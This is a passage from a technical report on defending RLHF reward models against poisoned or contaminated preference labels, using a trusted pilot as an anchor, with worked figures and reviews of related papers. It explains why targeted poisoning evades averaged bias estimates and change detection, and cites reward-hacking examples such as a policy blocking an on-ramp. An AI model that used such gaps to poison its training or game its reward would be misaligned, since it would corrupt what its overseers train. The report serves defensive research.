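When later labels disagree with the pilot, an anchor assumes the pilot is right and treats the disagreement as suspect. The argument for this is that the developer chose and checked the pilot labellers, whereas later labels may come from anonymous accounts, and one person can run a thousand of those. Without an anchor, whoever supplies the most labels controls the reward. Anchoring does delay the response to an honest change in preferences, but the developer can investigate the disagreement and then update the reference.

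The argument against anchoring is that it gives the people who labelled first more influence only because they were first. In the example, the pilot supplies 10% of the labels but receives 74% of the weight, so each pilot label counts for as much as 25 later ones. The formula also gives newcomers less weight the more they disagree. If the new group grows from 20% of later labellers to half, the first response wins 50% of later comparisons, the apparent bias grows to −0.85, and the best weight on all the later data falls from 26% to 6%. The designer wants this if the newcomers are attackers, but if they are, say, users in a country where the product has just launched, the system becomes less responsive to them as their share of the user base grows.

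How serious this is depends on who was in the pilot. An anchor is easier to defend if the pilot labelers were a sample of the people the system will serve than if they were whichever contractors a vendor had available. Before choosing λ, the developer should at least look at where the two phases disagree. If the disagreement is concentrated in one language or one political topic, the developer may need more trusted labels there rather than a stronger anchor everywhere.

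The methods below mostly set this question aside. They treat the pilot labellers' preferences as the target and search for the λ that best recovers them.

### Tuning on held-out pilot labels

The simplest method is to keep some pilot labels out of the reference, train the final reward with several values of λ, and choose the λ whose reward best predicts the held-out labels. Labels held out from the later data are unsuitable because they share the contamination, so using them would lead to a λ near zero.

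Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. Their penalty pulls the parameters towards zero rather than towards a reference, but choosing its strength poses the same problem. Fixing the strength too high reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and fixing it too low left the classifier vulnerable. Choosing it on a small trusted dataset worked well with or without an attack. The chosen strength also rose as the researchers added more poisoned data, which is what the formula for λ* would predict for an anchor. They note that ordinary cross-validation lacks this advantage, because every split of a poisoned dataset contains poison.

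For a reward model, the main difficulty is having too few labels. In the running example, the average reward gap is 0.75 with λ = 0.66 and 0.52 with λ = 0.023. The better of these two values of λ lowers the expected loss on a held-out pilot label by 0.011, but individual labels are so noisy that the standard error of this difference is 0.007 with 200 labels. A developer who sets aside a fifth of a 1,000-label pilot would therefore have only weak evidence about whether to anchor strongly or hardly at all, even if every held-out label were on a pair like this one. Cross-validation within the pilot uses the labels more efficiently because each one is held out once, but it requires training the reward model several times for each λ.

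### Estimating the bias from the disagreement

A developer can also estimate b from the difference D between the later gap and the pilot gap, and put the estimate into the formula for w*. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, study the rule

w = v0 / (D² + v0 + v1).

Random error alone makes D² equal to v0 + v1 on average, so the rule tends to overestimate the bias and give extra weight to the pilot. This caution appears useful. In all the simulations, the rule tolerated a larger bias than the alternatives did at the settings used for the comparison before doing worse than the unbiased estimate alone.

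No such rule can outperform the unbiased estimate at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues explain that D contains the pilot's random error, so estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the gap. They prove that when the two estimates are independent, their rule's squared error is at most 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate. The ratio returns towards 1 as the bias becomes very large, because the disagreement is then easy to detect. Biases do the most harm when they are large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably.

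An alternative is to test whether the phases differ significantly and pool them if they don't. Zhang and colleagues analyse a version of this for cases where the bias may be large. We can compare the approaches on the running example, assuming normally distributed errors and known variances.

| Rule | Squared error, 20% flipped | Squared error, later data clean |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 0.048 | 0.048 |
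| Pool according to precision | 0.110 | 0.005 |
| Pool unless a 5% test finds a difference | 0.095 | 0.017 |
| Rule of Oberst and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Best weight, with b known | 0.035 | 0.005 |

The test does badly because it detects the contamination only 35% of the time and otherwise pools the data as if they were clean. The rule of Oberst and colleagues halves the pilot's error when the later data are clean and increases it only slightly when they aren't. Its error rises to about 0.058 at a bias of 0.61, the value in the first section's example, which is close to the rule's worst case for a pilot of this size. But with 20% of labels flipped, the rule gains nothing from 900 extra labels.

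Choosing λ is easier when many pairs share a similar amount of contamination. Subtracting v0 + v1 from D² gives an unbiased estimate of b². For one pair, this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than b² itself (0.128). Averaging over 100 independent pairs cuts the standard deviation to 0.018, which is precise enough to choose a sensible λ. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) similarly estimates the total squared error of a combination rule from the data, without knowing the true values, so that an analyst can compare settings of the rule.

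However, a λ that is right on average can be badly wrong for a particular pair. If an attacker poisons only questions about one company, the average disagreement across all topics will be tiny, and the estimated λ will be too small to protect those questions.

Zhang and colleagues identify a problem with estimating a separate bias for every batch or vendor. When there are many sources with different biases, the fitted weights can combine positive and negative biases so that the sources together match the trusted estimate, including its random error. The final estimate then appears to draw on a lot of data but mostly repeats the error in the small trusted sample. Using one pooled bias estimate for all the sources largely prevents this, but gives up the chance to cancel a positive bias in one source against a negative bias in another.

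### Allowing a few large departures

The squared penalty on gaps discourages large departures from the reference much more than small ones. For a single pair and a flexible model, an absolute penalty, λ|g − g_ref|, instead keeps the gap exactly at its reference value unless the later preference rate differs from the pilot's by more than λ. When it does, the fitted rate moves toward the later rate but stops λ short of it. With λ = 0.05 and a pilot rate of 70%, a later rate of 68% leaves the fitted rate at 70%, a later rate of 62% gives 67%, and a later rate of 20% gives 25%.

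This suits a designer who expects contamination to cause small errors everywhere and genuine changes to be few and large, such as a new law that makes some old answers wrong. It is a poor choice against targeted poisoning, which also produces a few large departures that the anchor would leave almost intact.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use an absolute penalty for the opposite purpose. They give each comparison its own correction δ_i and model the preference for the winner as

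σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) + δ_i),

with a penalty of λ|δ_i|. When a label strongly contradicts the reward, a large δ_i explains it away, so the label has less effect on the reward. For a given reward, the best correction is

δ_i = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(y_w) − r(y_l)), 0}.

This caps any label's pull on the reward gap at λ, when it could ordinarily be as high as 1. Unlike the trimming method of Mandal and colleagues, it keeps suspicious comparisons but limits their influence.

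Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Their bound includes a term proportional to the corrupted share of labels, so if that share stays at 20%, the term doesn't shrink as data accumulate. In simulated robot control, where they corrupted the labels in three ways, the method beat standard training on every task. It also beat ordinary direct preference optimisation on dialogue and summarisation, with a language model as judge.

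But the cap affects honest labels too. Take λ = 0.5, which halves the maximum pull of a label. On a pair where honest labellers prefer the first response 70% of the time, the method treats some of the honest minority's labels as outliers and gives a gap of 1.30 instead of 0.85. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, this exaggeration happens to offset the shrinkage from the flips, and the gap is 0.82. If a shared bias has reduced the share of labels preferring the first response to 42%, the method treats honest labels as the outliers and moves the gap further in the wrong direction, from −0.32 to −0.57. The developer could run a pilot to find out which of these cases applies, but the method doesn't use one.

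### Transfer learning with the Bradley–Terry model

*Multi-Attribute Preferences* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi, 2024) contains the closest existing theory. Its method ranks objects on one primary attribute, such as overall preference, using extra comparisons on secondary attributes such as taste or smell. It fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the data and then corrects that model using the primary data alone, with a squared penalty for moving away from the pooled estimate.

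The roles are reversed compared with a trusted pilot. Their anchor is the large, possibly biased pooled estimate, and the data that they trust provide the correction. A strong anchor in their method therefore means relying on the biased data, so their recommended values of λ can't be used for a pilot. The structure of the error carries over, though. With M objects, a share q of all pairs compared, and m1 primary and m2 secondary comparisons per pair, they show that for a large enough λ the largest error is at most a constant times

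d + κ √(log M / (M q (m1 + m2))),

where κ grows with the spread of the objects' scores and d is the largest difference between the pooled and the primary scores. Extra secondary data shrink the second term but have no effect on d. The method improves on the corresponding bound for primary data alone only if d is small compared with the random error in the primary data. For a pilot, this means that later data are most useful when the contamination bias is smaller than the pilot's own standard error, which agrees with the formula for w*.

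One step of their proof also works with the roles swapped. For a single gap with true value g_true and true preference rate p,

|g − g_true| ≤ |g_ref − g_true| + |p − p1| / λ.

The error is at most the reference's error plus a contamination term that falls as λ rises. With 20% of labels flipped and λ = 0.66, the contamination term is 0.08 / 0.66 = 0.12, compared with a typical reference error of 0.22.

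Hermes and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, choosing λ by cross-validation on the primary comparisons. With 20 objects, ten secondary attributes and 500 comparisons on each attribute, the average error was 0.37 using primary data alone and 0.26 using all the data pooled. The method's average error was 0.17 when they told it which attributes were closely related to the primary one, and 0.25 when it had to identify them. But using secondary data slightly increased the error when primary data were plentiful and even the most closely related attributes differed more from the primary one. With 10 objects, five secondary attributes and 1,500 comparisons on each, the error was 0.14 with the method and 0.12 without it.

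A developer with a pilot could screen batches of later labels using the procedure for finding related attributes. That procedure adds one secondary dataset at a time and keeps it unless predictions of held-out primary labels become noticeably worse. All the comparisons from one person should go in the same part of the split, since otherwise the test would partly measure how well the model recognises individual labellers. The screen would reject poisoned batches, but also batches from new groups with different preferences.

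A batch that passes the screen can still have a large effect. In an application to eba, a West African food made from cassava, all seven secondary attributes passed. Adding them moved the variety Sape from first place to seventh, and none of the new top three had been in the top four before. There is no independent record of which ranking is right.

The theory also requires the pooled preference rates to fit a single Bradley–Terry model, and rates pooled from different groups generally don't. It covers a fixed list of objects rather than a neural network that scores new responses. It assumes the biased comparisons are independent of each other, so it doesn't cover an attacker who coordinates them.

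### Tuning against a simulated attacker

An attacker who knows how the developer chooses λ can adapt the attack to that method. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues simulate a contest in which, step by step, the defender adjusts the penalty to lower the loss on trusted data and the attacker adjusts the poisoned examples to raise it. Although the simulated attacker knows everything, including the trusted data, the researchers found that regularisation protected the classifiers better than earlier work had suggested, because earlier simulations kept the penalty fixed while the attack grew stronger.

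Such a simulation shows what one attack can do, and a cleverer attacker might do more. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a certificate, an upper limit on the average damage that any attacker of a certain kind can cause. The attacker sees the model after every update and uses what it sees to choose the next poisoned example. This is realistic for a system that keeps learning from its users, since attackers can try the current version and see what worked. At each step, the example is poisoned with probability ε.

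They treat the attack as a sequential decision problem, in which the current parameters are the state and the poisoned example is the attacker's move, and derive the certificate from a relaxed version of that problem. They then choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation to minimise

(loss without an attack) + κ × (certificate),

averaged over simulated or related datasets. The developer sets κ according to how much ordinary performance is worth giving up for protection. For one image task, telling the digit 1 from 7, they chose the settings using other pairs of digits. With 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificate allowed.

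They also trained a reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. Poorly chosen settings gave higher certified limits on the damage and left the model more vulnerable to actual attacks. This is the closest any of these certificates comes to RLHF, but the setup still differs considerably. The reward is a linear function of features from a fixed language model, the model learns from numerical ratings rather than comparisons, and the penalty pulls its weights towards zero instead of a trusted reference.

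Part of the argument extends to anchoring. If every example's features have length at most 1, each training step shrinks the distance from the penalty's centre by a fixed proportion, then adds a limited amount for the new example. If θ_ref is the centre and training starts there, the distance can never exceed 1/λ, whatever the attacker observes and however they respond. This matches the limit of B/λ from the previous section, so that limit also holds against adaptive attackers when the reward is linear. The sharper certificates would need a new derivation for an anchored loss. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, so a developer with a neural reward model can tune λ against simulated attacks but cannot certify the result.

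## Choosing the size of the pilot

Every pilot label reduces the random error in the reference, but a carefully checked label usually costs more than a later one. The best pilot size therefore depends on how many pilot labels a batch of later labels can replace. If the later labels are contaminated, the batch may replace only a few dozen.

### What later labels are worth

Take a pair that people compared in both phases, with pilot variance v0, later variance v1 and contamination bias b. At the best weight from the previous section, the expected squared error is v0(v1 + b²) / (v0 + v1 + b²). Its reciprocal, the precision, has a simpler form:

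1/error = 1/v0 + 1/(v1 + b²).

The precisions of the two sources add. As later labels accumulate, v1 falls towards zero and the second term rises towards a limit of 1/b². Each pilot label contributes I0 = p(1 − p) to the precision, so any number of later labels adds at most as much precision as 1/(I0 b²) pilot labels.

In the running example with 20% of later labels flipped, I0 is 0.21 and b² is 0.128, so the cap is about 37.

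| Later labels on the pair | Worth in pilot labels, 20% flipped | Worth in pilot labels, later data clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 28 | 100 |
| 900 | 36 | 900 |
| Unlimited | 37 | Unlimited |

The cap falls steeply as contamination rises, from about 540 pilot labels when 5% of later labels are flipped, to 140 at 10% and 17 at 30%.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they add control patients from old trials to a new one. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* recounts that the statistician Pocock asked in an early paper how many additional patients the historical data provide. When the old and new patients differ, adding the old ones can bias the estimated treatment effect.

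These exchange rates are also optimistic, because the best weight requires knowing b, which the developer can only estimate.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a later label costs 1 unit, a pilot label costs c, and the developer has B units to spend on this pair. The task is to maximise the total precision,

n0 I0 + n1 I1 / (1 + n1 I1 b²), subject to c n0 + n1 = B,

where I1 is the information in one later label. An extra unit spent on the pilot adds I0/c. An extra unit spent on later labels adds I1 / (1 + n1 I1 b²)², which shrinks as n1 grows. The two are equal at

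n1* = (√(c I1/I0) − 1) / (I1 b²).

With 20% of later labels flipped, n1* is about 45 when c = 5 and 124 when c = 20. It does not depend on the budget, so once the developer has bought that many later labels on the pair, all the remaining money should go to the pilot.

The next table gives the expected squared error for a budget of 1,000 units. The first row with a pilot, at c = 1, repeats the earlier example of 100 pilot labels and 900 later labels.

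| Share of budget spent on the pilot | 20% flipped, c = 1 | 20% flipped, c = 5 | 20% flipped, c = 20 | Clean, c = 1 | Clean, c = 5 | Clean, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 25% | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
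| 75% | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.095 |

(At c = 20, a 10% share buys only five pilot labels. The variance formula is rough for so few.)

If both kinds of label cost the same and the pilot is clean, a larger pilot is always at least as good as a smaller one, because a developer could recreate the contaminated data by flipping 20% of the clean labels at random. (The approximate formula gives an optimum of two later labels out of 1,000, but the difference is negligible.) Cost, time and the length of the clean phase therefore limit the pilot's size.

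When pilot labels cost more, a developer who is unsure about contamination may prefer a more even split. At c = 20, reducing the pilot's share from 90% to 50% raises the error by about a fifth if the later data are contaminated, but lowers it by nearly three quarters if they are clean.

Realistic values of c vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference-data project, notes that labels from a language model are often 10 to 100 times cheaper than full human annotation. Its budgeting recipe is to set aside money for human-verified labels and spend the rest on machine labelling. If later labels come free from a product's users, the developer can collect them all and still spend the whole budget on the pilot.

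*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different setting. The paper estimates quantities such as the relationship between hedging and politeness in online requests. The developer can buy either the true politeness score of a request or a cheaper judgement of which of two AI-generated scores is closer to the truth. Without some true scores, the estimate does not approach the right answer as data accumulate. The cheaper judgements are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

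A real budget also has to cover many distinctions, such as accuracy, warmth and length. If 10,000 units are split evenly across 50 unrelated distinctions, each gets 200. At c = 20, the formula allocates 124 of those to later labels, and the other 76 buy fewer than four pilot labels. So contaminated labels are most useful when the budget per distinction is small, which is also when the developer has the least evidence about how contaminated they are.

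### Whether a pilot repays its cost

The best-developed theory of pilot size, in Yamin's *When and How to Pilot* (2026), concerns a different kind of pilot, one for an experiment that compares a treatment with no treatment. The experimenter uses the pilot to estimate which group's outcomes vary more, then assigns more of the remaining participants to that group. For a total of n participants, Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3), which is 100 out of 1,000 or 466 out of 10,000. In the worst case, a pilot of fixed size provides no more information as the experiment grows, while a pilot that takes a fixed share of the participants uses too many of them for exploration.

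A developer should not use this rule to size an anchoring pilot. In Yamin's setting, later observations are as trustworthy as the pilot's, so the pilot only needs to be large enough to guide their allocation, and its best share of the budget shrinks as the budget grows. Contaminated later labels stop adding precision after a point, so the best share for an anchoring pilot grows with the budget. In the running example at c = 5, that share is about 55% for a budget of 100 units and 95% for a budget of 1,000.

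Yamin also shows that any plan that adjusts the experiment in response to its pilot does worse than running no pilot in at least one possible population, so the case for a pilot has to rest on some expectation about the data. This result does have a close parallel here. In the table above, every unit spent on costly pilot labels is wasted if the later data turn out to be clean, so a developer needs some reason to expect contamination.

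An experiment with real labels gave more discouraging results for pilots used for planning. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) considered a team that wants to know how often people would approve of a system's answers but can have people check only some of them. An automatic judge scores all the answers, and the team divides them into ten groups by score. The team can then use the scores alone to decide how many answers to check in each group, or first run a pilot to measure where human judgements vary most.

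Liu and colleagues had 250 labels for each of 19 question-answering systems and spent 50 of them on the pilot. On all 19 systems, allocating labels by the pilot gave a larger squared error than allocating them by the scores alone, with a median increase of about 10%. The pilot had only about five labels per group, so its estimates of variation were too noisy. Averaging the pilot's allocation with the score-based one beat the scores alone on 17 of the 19 systems, with a median improvement of about 7%. But in eight tests on preference data, the averaged allocation won only once.

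All the labels in this study were equally trustworthy, so the pilot could improve the allocation of labels, but there was no contamination for it to correct. This makes the study weak evidence against a trusted pilot, but better evidence against using a small pilot to plan the rest of the labelling in detail, such as by collecting few later labels on topics where the pilot happened to show little disagreement. Liu and colleagues recommend that teams without relevant past labels skip the planning pilot.

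### Why a percentage is a poor guide

A pilot fraction of 10% could mean 100 labels or 10,000. On a single pair with a 70% preference rate, the standard error of the gap would be 0.22 in the first case and 0.022 in the second. A developer can instead choose an acceptable standard error s for the gaps that matter and calculate

n0 = 1 / (s² p(1 − p)).

A standard error of 0.2 requires about 120 labels on the pair, and 0.1 requires about 480. The target standard error should be well below the bias the developer fears, or the pilot's error could do as much harm as the contamination.

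The spread of feature differences across the comparisons matters as much as the number of comparisons. Suppose a linear reward has ten features and the pilot has 1,000 comparisons, all nearly evenly matched. If each pair differs in only one feature, by one unit, there are 100 comparisons per feature and each weight has a standard error of 0.20. If all ten features differ by one unit in every pair, in independently chosen directions, every comparison provides information about every weight, and the standard error falls to 0.063. Reaching that precision with single-feature pairs would take 10,000 comparisons. The gain holds only while the pairs stay fairly evenly matched.

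In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on two datasets of 50,000 small images each, one with 10 classes and one with 100. They kept a trusted share of the labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates from 0% to 100%, in one test by moving labels from each class to another. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified, averaged over those rates.

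| Classes | Trusted share | Trusted labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Distillation | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 39.6 | 53.3 | 29.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 25% | 17.4 | 52.7 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 5% | 82.4 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 27.1 |
| 100 | 25% | 52.2 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 24.7 |

A 5% share is 2,500 trusted images in both datasets, which is about 250 per class in one and 25 per class in the other. Distillation, the label-mixing method that works like the probability penalty, is the closest method here to anchoring. With 250 trusted images per class, it did better than training on the trusted labels alone and better than training on all the labels. With 25 per class, it did worse than both, which suggests that using a reference fitted to too small a pilot can be worse than using no reference.

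Gold loss correction, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, uses trusted labels to estimate how often each true class receives each wrong label, then accounts for those rates when training on the untrusted data. This requires fewer trusted labels than fitting a classifier to them alone.

The same idea would remove the cap on later labels in the running example. If the developer knows that exactly 20% of labels are flipped at random, the observed 62% implies a true rate of (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 70%. Each later label is then worth about 0.32 of a pilot label, so 900 later labels are worth about 290 pilot labels instead of 36. CleanRM uses trusted comparisons for a related correction. But the calculation works only if the pilot can measure the error rate and the same rate applies to the other labels, so targeted poisoning would defeat it.

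Reward models start from pretrained language models, so they may need fewer trusted labels than these image classifiers did. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) describes a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal activations with 500 labelled pairs. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the classifier matched 58% of the labels in HH-RLHF, not far below the 63% agreement among people on that dataset. It matched 62% in UltraFeedback and 75% in Nectar, another preference dataset. Fine-tuning the model on the same 500 pairs was less accurate on the first two datasets but reached 86% on Nectar. The number of labels a pilot needs depends on the data and on how the developer fits the reference. These accuracies measure only how well a model ranks responses, whereas an anchor also needs reasonable gaps between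 their scores.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments that directly vary the share of "anchor" labels. Fang and colleagues train a reward model that predicts both an average reward for each response and how much people's opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of these two quantities, so they add labels that place each response below, between or above two quality thresholds. These labels are not a pilot, since an existing reward model or a language-model judge supplies them.

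Fang and colleagues varied the share of available anchor labels from 10% to 100%. With half of them, their method still beat nearly all the alternatives on a standard test of reward models. In simulations where they corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels, it still outperformed the same model without anchors. But the anchor labels contain information about absolute quality that comparisons don't provide, so a developer can't use this result to decide what share of comparisons to trust. Some of the benefit may also come from the model that supplied the labels. One labeling model scored 93% on the same test. A reward model of about the same size scored 82% when trained with its labels, compared with 72% for a standard reward model trained on the same comparisons.

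### When to end the pilot

The easiest changes to plan for are those the developer controls, such as opening the labelling tool to the public or hiring a new vendor. The pilot should end before such a change, even if that leaves the pilot smaller than planned. The developer should not end it just because the results look convincing. Someone who keeps collecting labels until one response has a clear lead will tend to overestimate the gap, because a chance run of favourable labels can end the collection early. Liu and colleagues found a related bias when a team uses pilot results to decide how many more labels to collect and then averages all the labels together.

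Running the pilot slightly past an unnoticed start of contamination does little harm, because the extra labels add some bias but also reduce the random error. For a large pilot, the two effects cancel when the number of contaminated labels reaches 1/(I0 b²), the cap of 37 given earlier. In the running example, the exact break-even point is about 60 extra labels for a pilot of 100 and 40 for a pilot of 1,000, so the break-even overrun is a much smaller fraction of the larger pilot.

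Detecting the change usually takes longer than that. CUSUM, a standard method, keeps a running total of the evidence that the preference rate has changed, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 labels on average, the typical delay is about ln(10,000) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new rate and the old one. For a fall from 70% to 62%, that is about 630 labels on the pair.

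Golden questions reveal a change much faster. If careful labellers answer them correctly 95% of the time, flipping 20% of the answers lowers this to 77%, and the same method detects the change after about 50 answers. But if only one comparison in ten is a golden question, the developer will collect about 500 comparisons before detecting the change. The developer should then move at least the last several hundred comparisons out of the pilot and treat them as later data. Golden questions would still miss a bias that affects only close comparisons.

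A developer can also look for the change afterwards. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, divide a sequence of comparisons into segments and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each. They choose the division with the lowest total loss, plus a fixed penalty for each segment so that the method doesn't treat every chance fluctuation as a change. For m items, with every pair equally likely to be compared, their guarantee requires

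Δ · κ² to exceed a multiple of m² log(Tm),

where T is the total number of comparisons, Δ is the length of the shortest segment and κ is the size of the change, measured across all the items' scores together. Halving the change therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed. If contamination shifts every score by a similar amount, κ² grows in proportion to m, so the required number grows only slightly faster than m. If it shifts only a few scores, the number grows slightly faster than m², which makes targeted poisoning much harder to find. The requirement is also stricter when few comparisons link one group of items to another.

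The theory assumes that the same items keep reappearing, but a typical reward-model dataset has new responses for every prompt. To use the theory, the developer would have to keep a small fixed set of responses in rotation throughout both phases. The theory also assumes that changes are abrupt. Strain that builds over several months has no single starting point, so the developer would do better to set a conservative end date for the pilot before labelling begins.

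## What experiments with reference rewards and trusted labels found

No study appears to have tested anchoring a reward model to a trusted pilot when the later labels are contaminated. Several experiments cover parts of the method. Some keep a reward model close to a fixed reference, but either the labels are correct or the reference contains no preferences. Others use a small set of trusted labels to correct the rest, without building a reference reward.

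### Repairing a reward that a person wrote

The closest relative of an anchored reward comes from simulated control tasks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person has written by hand and use comparisons to correct it. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), sets

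r = r_proxy + g,

where r_proxy is the hand-written reward and g is a correction that a neural network learns. Both give a number to each step of a simulation, and the reward of a whole run is the sum over its steps, with later steps counting slightly less. The hand-written reward stays fixed, as r_ref does in anchoring, and g measures how far the final reward has moved from it.

PBRR adds two penalties to the logistic loss. When a label agrees with the hand-written reward about which of two runs is better, the penalty is the sum of the squared corrections to both runs. The gap between the runs' rewards changes by the difference between the two corrections. The square of that difference is at most twice the penalty, so the penalty also limits how far the gap can move. When a label contradicts the hand-written reward, PBRR penalises only the correction to the run that the labeller preferred.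 A comparison gives information only about the gap, so training could fix a wrong ranking by raising the preferred run's reward or lowering the other's. The one-sided penalty steers training towards lowering, because hand-written rewards often go wrong by overrating some behaviour.

The experiments used four tasks in which a policy trained on the hand-written reward behaves badly.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the policy does | Comparisons per round |
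|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Omits their political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
| Merging onto a highway | Counts only average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic flows freely | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Treats tomatoes as watered whenever the agent stands at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

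In each round, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared every run from the current policy with every run from a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The 6,241 comparisons in the pandemic task come from only 79 runs of each policy, so they contain much less independent evidence than 6,241 comparisons of separate runs would. A simulated labeller produced all the labels by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the true reward.

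In PBRR, the reference is suspect and the labels are reliable, which is the opposite of anchoring to a pilot. Its experiments therefore show whether a penalty towards an imperfect reference helps a reward model learn from good comparisons, but not whether the penalty protects against bad ones.

The experiments tested PBRR against alternatives that included learning a reward from scratch and learning the correction g with the ordinary loss, each with and without a constraint on the policy. With nine repetitions per method, PBRR beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the traffic task, it did about as well as the best alternative. No alternative significantly beat it on any task once the comparisons began.

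Removing both penalties made training less stable and lowered the true reward on all four tasks. Removing only one did harm on just two tasks. The penalty on pairs where the label agreed with the hand-written reward mattered more in the pandemic task, while the one-sided penalty mattered more in the insulin task.

The tomato task shows why the penalties help. The reference policy waters only three of the tomatoes, but labellers rightly prefer its runs to those of a policy that stands at the sprinkler. With the ordinary loss, training fits this preference partly by raising the reward of every place the reference policy visits, so the next policy goes to the same three tomatoes and never tries the others. With the penalties, training mostly lowers the reward of the sprinkler and leaves the rest of the hand-written reward alone.

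The choice of comparisons also matters. A method that chooses pairs by the model's uncertainty still needed more comparisons than PBRR on every task except traffic, even with PBRR's penalties added. The paper explains the difference with a simple case of 100 options, in which the hand-written reward overrates one option but is otherwise good enough to identify the best. Comparing the current top-rated option with a reference option exposes the error immediately, whereas comparing random pairs takes 50 attempts on average to include the overrated option.

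The same approach can also stop too early. If the new favourite is better than the reference option, the label matches the hand-written reward and the penalty discourages further changes. An even better option that the hand-written reward underrates may then never be compared. A pilot could cause a similar problem if the developer used it to choose which later responses people see.

A bad enough reference is worse than none. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward in the tomato task with a random neural network, PBRR did not get close to the best possible policy. They suggest learning from scratch in such cases. PBRR still worked with rewards that underrated good behaviour, although it needed more comparisons in the tomato task. Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar to the random-network result in image classification when there were too few trusted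 labels.

Only one of the tests varied the quality of the labels. In the tomato task, performance fell when the researchers made the simulated labeller noisy enough to lower its accuracy from 90% to 75% on the same pairs. A much smaller increase in noise had no visible effect. But this kind of noise weakens every preference without reversing any, so it is a milder test than contamination.

PBRR's penalties would probably work poorly as protection against contamination. Their weight falls in proportion to the number of labels that agree with the hand-written reward, so the reference loses influence as labels accumulate. This makes sense when the labels are honest, but if they share a bias, the best anchor strength approaches a constant, as the section on anchor strength explained.

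The one-sided penalty is a bigger problem. In an earlier example, every later label favoured the worse response, and an anchor with λ = 0.5 stopped the gap at −0.10. Under PBRR, all those labels would contradict the reference, and the penalty would restrain only the score of the response they favour, so the score of the better response could fall without limit. The paper also proves that, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes that every label is correct.

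A repaired reward can also become unreliable if a policy trains on it for too long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. This worked in the pandemic and traffic tasks, but in the insulin task the policy eventually got worse. They recommend training a new policy for about as long as the policies that supplied the comparisons were trained.

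### Preserving features instead of preferences

Another experiment, in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), has wrong labels but a different kind of reference. The paper studies weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. Researchers use this setup to represent people supervising systems more capable than they are. The setup is relevant to contamination because a small model tends to repeat its mistakes, so collecting more of its labels doesn't remove them.

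Le and colleagues split each preference training set in half. They trained a small model on the original labels in one half and used it to label the other half. A large model then learned from those new labels alone. They used pairs of models from two families, with 1 to 2 billion parameters in the small model and 8 billion in the large one. For helpfulness and for harmlessness, they trained on one of three datasets and tested on all three.

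The ANCHOR method keeps a frozen copy of the large model from before this training. It compares the two models' final-layer activations for each token of a response and adds the average squared difference, multiplied by λ, to the logistic loss.

A reward model usually computes its score as wᵀh, where h contains the final activations and w the weights of the scoring layer. ANCHOR differs from a pilot anchor because it restrains only h. Reversing the sign of w would therefore reverse every ranking without increasing the penalty. ANCHOR preserves the model's ability to distinguish between responses, but the labels still determine which ones score higher.

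The next table covers the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. It gives the large model's accuracy minus the small model's, in percentage points.

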